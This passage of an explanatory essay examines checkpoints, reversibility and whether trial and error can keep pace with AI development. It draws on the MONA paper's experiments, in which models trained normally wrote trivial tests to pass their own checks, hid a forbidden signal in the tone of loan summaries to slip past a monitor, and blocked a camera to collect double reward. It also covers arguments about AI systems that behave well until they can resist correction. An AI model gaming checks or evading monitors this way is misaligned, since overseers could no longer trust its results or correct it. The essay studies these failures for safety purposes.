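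Moving the checkpoint to a later date creates another problem if each step removes alternatives. Suppose the company dismantles its old production line to make room for the pilot, so that it loses $140 million if it then abandons a bad plan. Even a pilot that always reveals the truth now has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 140 − 5 = −$1 million

The company should carry out the checkpoint before it dismantles the existing line, or build the pilot elsewhere. Google's operators could leave AI control at any time because the old control rules were still in place. With an engineered organism that spreads, the first field trial may make it impossible to return to the earlier state.

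People may also continue a bad plan because they have already spent money on it. Suppose the company has spent $150 million on a factory and needs another $50 million to finish it, but now expects it to be worth only $30 million when finished. Finishing it would lose another $20 million. The $150 million is gone either way and should not affect the decision. If the finished factory would instead be worth $80 million, the company should finish it, even though the project as a whole would lose $120 million.

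In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students divided research money between two parts of an imaginary company. When the part they had first chosen did badly, they gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice from somebody else. A company can reduce this bias by writing down its reasons for stopping a plan before the plan starts, and by letting someone who did not approve the plan decide whether to stop it.

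### Training an AI system on approval instead of outcomes

An AI system that learns from results may also learn to produce plans that pass their checkpoints without being good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, test a training method meant to prevent this. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI system to choose each action i so as to maximize the total reward from then on:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ

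An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get, even if it does so by cheating. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval A:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

The overseer bases the approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, and must not base it on what actually happens. The AI system can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer considers useful.

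Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. An automated judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. When the task was to return a sorted list, the model given ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, so its program could pass by returning the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower on the tests it had written itself but higher on tests it had never seen.

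In another setting, a model summarized invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected them from its own summaries. It was not supposed to consider nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while an applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for each right decision and −1 for each wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could score at most

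0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than identical Welsh ones and to base its decision on the tone of the description. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third setting was a simple game in which an agent should push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes for a double reward, but MONA did not. The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues let the agent plan more steps ahead.

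It also returned when approval depended on results. In the loan setting, the researchers let an unchanging copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to make the rewarded decision.

People still need the results at a checkpoint to decide whether to stop a plan. But if they also use those results to train the system that writes the plans, it may learn what gets past the checkpoint, much as OpenAI's model learned what earned a thumbs-up. A company can reduce this risk by keeping some of its checkpoint measurements out of training.

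### What MONA costs in performance

MONA will normally earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training. This was an advantage in the experiments, because the measured reward was flawed and ordinary training exploited the flaws. When the measured reward is right, earning less of it is a disadvantage. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move, because no overseer would have seen its value beforehand.

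The MONA paper proves that the method could still find the best plan if the overseer judged every step perfectly. If approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, an ideally trained agent does at least as well as the expert. These results assume that the reward and the approval are accurate, which is doubtful when nobody understands the plan.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested less than perfect approval in the camera game by replacing the ideal approval with the judgments of trained classifiers. In published data from the original experiments, systems given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while those trained using MONA with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The system in Heath's best run with classifiers also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributes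 this to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. A system that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so his result does not show that approval by classifiers is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to check. They do not recommend it for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that the method reduces performance and that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval itself.

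### What an overseer approves without following the plan

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to give approval. The safest is to approve a step only if the overseer could complete the plan from there, but this rules out any plan the overseer could not carry out. A less restrictive way is to judge how useful the step will be if the AI system continues, though the overseer still needs to see why the step helps.

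An overseer who cannot see this could consult better-informed people, for example through a prediction market. But in the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the model was cheating. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the cheating.

The AI system could also explain its step. This helps if the overseer can check the explanation, but otherwise the overseer may approve the step only because the explanation sounds convincing. MONA does not prevent this, because the system can persuade the overseer in a single step and be rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting the agent explain itself can make this kind of cheating more likely. A good record on earlier steps is better evidence, but only for similar steps.

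The overseer can still judge how much harm a step could do and whether people could undo it. Google's operators did much the same when they set limits for the cooling system without approving each choice. Farquhar and colleagues call such limits a sensible precaution for data centers, but warn that they are hard to define for less familiar tasks, where there are usually many ways to cause the same harm.

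Individually harmless steps can add up to a commitment. Suppose that under the factory plan the company changes suppliers in March, retrains its staff in June and lets the old line's maintenance contract expire in September. The company could reverse any one of these at little cost, but after all three it may be unable to restart the old line. Before each step, the overseer therefore has to check whether the company could still return to the old process after it, how long that would take and what it would cost. If returning after the September step would take a year and cost $140 million, the company should renew the maintenance contract until the pilot has shown whether the new process works.

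## Whether trial and reversal can keep pace with AI

A company that rebuilds its factory takes a few large steps a year and can check before each one whether it can be reversed. A software team with AI agents may take dozens of small steps a day. Some engineers see this speed as an advantage, since agents can repair a small mistake within minutes. Critics of trial and error reply that the worst mistakes may not show up in a trial, or may leave nobody able to repair them.

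### Cheap corrections and slow adoption

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, gave instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which wrote about a million lines. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. People may review these changes before they are merged but don't have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long by hand.

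This team lets few things hold up a change. For example, when a test fails only some of the time, agents often rerun it. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the practice would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

Suppose that reviewing a change costs $50 in salaries and delay, that 5% of changes have a flaw, and that a review catches half of the flaws. Skipping the review then saves money if

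0.05 × 0.5 × (cost of correction + harm before correction) < $50

which is true as long as the average flaw costs less than $2,000. Agents make corrections cheaper, and a longer queue makes waiting more expensive, so Lopopolo's argument becomes stronger as output grows. But neither reduces the harm that a flaw does before somebody notices it. OpenAI's product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so a failure probably cost little. In a payment system, the harm could pass $2,000 within seconds.

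Small flaws also accumulated because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up, then wrote down rules and had agents search for violations. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well such a program will hold together over years.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that society has time to learn. It distinguishes three stages, which are inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting them, and predicts that the largest effects will take decades. In slides on the essay, Narayanan argues that adoption happens at human speed, which limits innovation. Prospect reports two of the pair's reasons: hospital systems that predict sepsis have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars have taken far longer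 than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. If adoption is this slow where mistakes are dangerous, society can discover many problems while few people depend on the technology.

Adoption has been much faster in software. Google DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of technology professionals, found that 90% used AI at work three years after ChatGPT appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI companions and some harms of sycophancy surprised most observers, although other widely predicted harms, such as manipulated elections, have not materialized. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but objects that the essay uses this slowness to understate AI's impact.

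### Changes stacked on an undiscovered flaw

Corrections stay cheap only if a team finds a flaw before it has built much on top of it. The number of later changes is

stacked changes = release rate × detection time

If a team takes 100 days to discover a flaw, it will have released 100 changes on top of it at a rate of one a day, or 5,000 at a rate of 50 a day.

The flaw is only slightly harder to find in the larger stack. If the team can recreate the failure, it can find the flawed change by repeatedly halving the list of suspects, which takes 13 tests instead of seven. Removing the flaw is harder, because going back to the version before it would discard 5,000 improvements and repairs. Reversing only the flawed change would keep them, but if 1% of the later changes depend on it, the team has to rework 50 changes instead of one. People who cannot read the program will also struggle to find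 those 50.

A higher release rate also means that more undiscovered defects exist at the same time. If 1 in 1,000 releases contains a defect that takes 100 days to appear, a system with one release a day contains 0.1 such defects on average. With 50 releases a day, it contains five. These form ten pairs, and some pairs may cause a failure that neither defect would cause alone.

At 50 releases a day, the team would have to discover flaws within two days to keep the stack at 100 changes. Better monitoring can achieve this if a flaw already has symptoms that nobody has noticed, but it cannot make the conditions that trigger a latent defect occur sooner, such as 29 February or the heavy load that exposed Microsoft's July defect.

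Canary releases also become shorter. A team that runs 50 a day one after another has less than 29 minutes for each. A canary that receives 10,000 requests an hour handles 4,800 in that time. By the 3/p rule, it reliably reveals only faults that affect more than about 1 in 1,600 requests. The team could instead combine a day's changes into one release and watch it for 24 hours. But if each change has a 1% chance of failing the canary, about 40% of the combined releases will fail, and each failure holds up all 50 changes until the team finds the bad one.

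### Flaws that trial and error cannot fix

John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that most technology improves because engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He is concerned with AI systems that could kill everyone. He expects people to survive anyway if trial and error can make those systems safe, so he wants researchers to focus on the cases where it can't.

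In one of Wentworth's examples, a manager rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages. They make the program fail silently, so the manager sees fewer errors while customers have the same problems. Wentworth thinks that training AI systems on human approval similarly removes the flaws people notice and favors the ones they overlook. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o only partly supports this. Training on approval did produce flattery, and the trial missed it, but users recognized it within days.

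A trial can also succeed because nobody tested for the right danger. Wentworth imagines that an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works as promised, and its inventor publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. A pilot trial would not reveal this, however many people built the generator, unless somebody tried to make the bomb.

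His historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people over decades. He says only a test of that length and scale could have revealed the problem. But workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and some doctors warned the next year of slow harm to the public. Companies sold leaded gasoline for decades anyway, so the problem was partly a failure to act on evidence.

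One objection to Wentworth is that feedback comes in degrees. Fields differ in how soon results appear, how clear they are and how many attempts people get, and researchers can often restate a problem to make part of it testable. For instance, measuring the lead in garage workers' blood takes much less time than following a generation of children. Such a measurement helps only if somebody already suspects lead, but it can reveal a slow harm before its full effects appear.

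In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first attempt to operate an AI system capable of killing everyone has to succeed, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He also argues that checking the system's proposals first would not keep people safe, because they could not check any plan powerful enough to end the danger. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the first point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they cannot reach it for repairs once it meets conditions the tests did not reproduce.

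If they are right about the danger, a canary release of such a system would not protect anyone, because one copy could do all the harm. Mirror bacteria raise the same problem, so the scientists who studied them oppose even contained trials.

Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that the argument conflates two claims. He agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but not that people can learn little before it. He argues that researchers can experiment on weaker systems, produce failures on purpose and find out which remedies work. The two therefore disagree about how far those lessons apply to more capable systems. If a capable system behaves well only until it is strong enough to resist correction, its earlier good behavior is no evidence of what it will do later. Christiano's experiments would have to show that researchers can detect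 such a system while it is still weak.

Christiano also thinks that in almost every field, checking a result is much easier than producing it. The radio chips support this view, because engineers can measure an amplifier whose layout they could never have designed. The AI-designed virus genomes support it too, but researchers could check them by experiment only after choosing viruses that were safe to grow.

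Wentworth's story of a medieval lord depends on the same condition. The lord watches someone prepare gunpowder, which looks like a strange ritual to him. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets people see distant places. He lacks the knowledge to judge their arguments, and Wentworth considers it unwise for him to mix explosives in his backyard to find out. But the lord could run a staged trial by first burning a pinch of the powder, since a smaller amount makes a smaller explosion. A single mirror bacterium, by contrast, might be enough to start an epidemic.

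### Evidence from software teams

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether a company can handle more AI-written changes. It covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. After allowing for other changes at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

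The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

The share of pull requests that were reversed stayed flat, but the number of reversals still rose because there were more pull requests. For a typical developer, reversals grew by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, and nobody can tell from the data whether they repaired old defects or new AI-written ones. The study would also miss most defects that are slow to appear. It ended in April 2026, so a flaw introduced after 20 January that took 100 days to appear would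 have surfaced too late to count.

Over the whole study, the company's developers opened about 230 pull requests a day, or 23,000 in 100 days. They spread these over 364 repositories (separately stored bodies of code), so the average repository received about 63 in that time. Dividing a system into parts that depend little on one another therefore keeps the number of later changes built on most flaws much smaller than the company's total output.

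Google DORA's results are less favorable. In 2024, it found that AI adoption was associated with slightly slower delivery and less stable software. By 2025, adoption was associated with faster delivery, but people who relied more on AI still reported more instability, which roughly means that more of their releases needed urgent repair. Harvey, a leader of the project, considers this normal for a maturing technology because companies push for speed first and attend to stability later (TechTarget, 2025).

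Google DORA also tested an argument much like Lopopolo's, that rapid fixes might make instability less harmful. If so, instability should do less damage where people use more AI, but the researchers found no such effect. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout, and they conclude that the argument "does not hold up". Their survey cannot establish causation, and because 61% of respondents had never let an AI agent work largely unsupervised, its results apply more to AI assistants in 2025 than to teams like OpenAI's.

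More recent survey results look worse but deserve less trust. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders had experienced an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. The leaders also said that 35% of AI-written code went into use before their teams fully understood it. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools, and the 81% would include a large company that had one bad change among thousands of successful ones.

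### Less reading and Amazon's sign-off rule

At the company He et al. studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The software seems to have held up over those months, but fewer people would have known the code well enough to repair it in an emergency.

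Other studies also find that people review AI-assisted code less, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few heavy users may explain it. For "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. But when people do review AI-written code, they may take more care. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written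 code went through 11.8% more rounds.

Amazon tried to restore human review in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. An internal briefing had described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes this account, and a spokesperson told IT Brew (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*) that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

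The two accounts are partly compatible, because an engineer can follow an AI system's advice and then write a bad change by hand. But one related outage does not establish a trend, and outsiders cannot resolve the remaining disagreement without the incident reports. The episode is weak evidence that AI-written code causes outages, and stronger evidence that managers at a company with extensive experience of staged rollout did not want to rely on that method alone.

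Senior engineers' time also limits how many changes the sign-off rule can cover. Suppose a senior engineer spends ten hours a week approving the work of five colleagues. If each colleague opens 21.2 pull requests a month, the engineer has about 25 minutes for each request. At 44.3 a month, that falls to 12 minutes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the time per line would fall by about three quarters. Amazon could require approval only for changes that are hard to reverse or could affect many customers, and test the rest with canary releases.

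### Security patches that cannot wait

Attackers sometimes determine how quickly companies must act. AI systems now find security flaws so quickly that companies have to install many more patches, and an attacker with a similar system may find the same flaws. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier.

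Several American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages that month. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them to badly installed patches for flaws that AI had found. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that companies don't always have time to test every update. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. US officials said the outages were unrelated to one another, and a banking regulator called the one at JPMorgan Chase isolated. Warner's office could still be right, because separate outages can each result from a hurried patch, but no detailed public investigation has yet confirmed the cause.

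Even if each patch is as safe as before, installing more patches causes more failures. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, a company that installs 60 in a month has a 6% chance of at least one failure, and one that installs 1,200 has a 70% chance.

Testing a patch reduces the risk of an outage but leaves the flaw open for longer. Suppose an attack would cost a company $50 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening each day until the patch is installed, so each day of waiting costs an average of $50,000. The patch has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage, an expected loss of $200,000. A one-day canary release that catches three quarters of bad patches saves $150,000, so it is worth the wait. A second day that catches half of the remainder saves only $25,000, which is less than the wait costs. If attackers start using the flaw and the daily risk rises to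 1%, a day of waiting costs $500,000, more than even the first day of testing saves. An hour of waiting costs about $21,000, though, and is long enough to reveal a crash.

Companies therefore need to know which flaws are urgent. Kitson quotes a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who counted 100,000 publicly documented flaws in 2026, of which attackers had exploited more than 1,300. Companies can't reliably identify that 1.3% in advance. If they could, they could test the other patches at their usual pace. AI may also help attackers exploit more of the remaining flaws. Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. That is plausible for old software, but companies are also adding new code faster.

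Besides its target for resolving incidents, Microsoft aims to detect a security problem and safely deploy an urgent fix worldwide within an hour, IBTimes UK reports. Jason Henderson, the executive who set the goal, acknowledged that Microsoft was not yet meeting it. In a separate incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach all servers, at least 120 times as long as the one-hour target.

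An hour is long enough for a few short stages. If Microsoft used five stages of 12 minutes each and the first handled 10,000 requests an hour, it would process 2,000 requests. That would expose a fault like CrowdStrike's and most faults that affect more than about 1 in 700 requests, but not a defect that needs a rare load or one that appears at the end of the month. The faster system also adds a risk, because a faulty repair that passes those stages will reach every server within the hour.

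### What AI-run monitoring can add

People can fall behind because AI systems produce too many outputs to examine, or because the outputs are too hard to judge. AI-run monitoring helps much more with the number than with the difficulty.

At OpenAI, Codex can start a separate copy of the product for every change, with its own logs and measurements, and check that it meets requirements such as a two-second limit on important tasks. Lopopolo says Codex also reproduces reported bugs and records videos before and after the repair. A team could use such agents to watch 50 canary releases, more than a small group of people could watch closely. Microsoft plans to have AI agents help engineers analyze data on the health of its systems. During the November outage, an agent might have noticed sooner that servers were missing, and people could have confirmed it by counting the servers.

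Agents can also mislead the people they assist. In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem, though the same reservation about Undo's interest applies. A confident wrong diagnosis is especially damaging when every minute of an outage does harm.

False alarms limit how much human work a monitor saves. Suppose that five of 5,000 changes are flawed, and that the monitor catches four of them but also flags 2% of the sound ones. People then have to investigate 104 changes and be able to tell which four are flawed. That is far less work than examining all 5,000, but 96% of the alarms are false, and tired staff may start to dismiss them.

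That ability is missing when the outputs are too hard to judge. Suppose an AI-written program calculates pensions from a mistaken reading of the law. It responds quickly, reports no errors and pays everyone on time, so the usual measurements show no problem. A second AI system may make the same mistake, since models often share errors. If it flags the mistake, an administrator who doesn't know the law is like Wentworth's lord, with two advisers who disagree and no way to choose between them.

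A pension lawyer could calculate a random sample of pensions by hand. If the program got all 200 in the sample right, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of all its pensions are wrong. The work is about the same whether the program calculates 10,000 pensions or 10 million. Sampling therefore lets a few people keep up with a huge number of outputs, as long as they can judge each one they sample and a small share of errors is tolerable. It doesn't help with a plan that no lawyer or engineer can evaluate, and it will probably miss a single disastrous error.

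A team has to slow down when only time will show whether an output is good. For example, if payroll errors appear only at the end of the month, a company could limit itself to 100 changes to its payroll program between paydays. That allows about three changes a day, even if its agents could deliver 50 a day.
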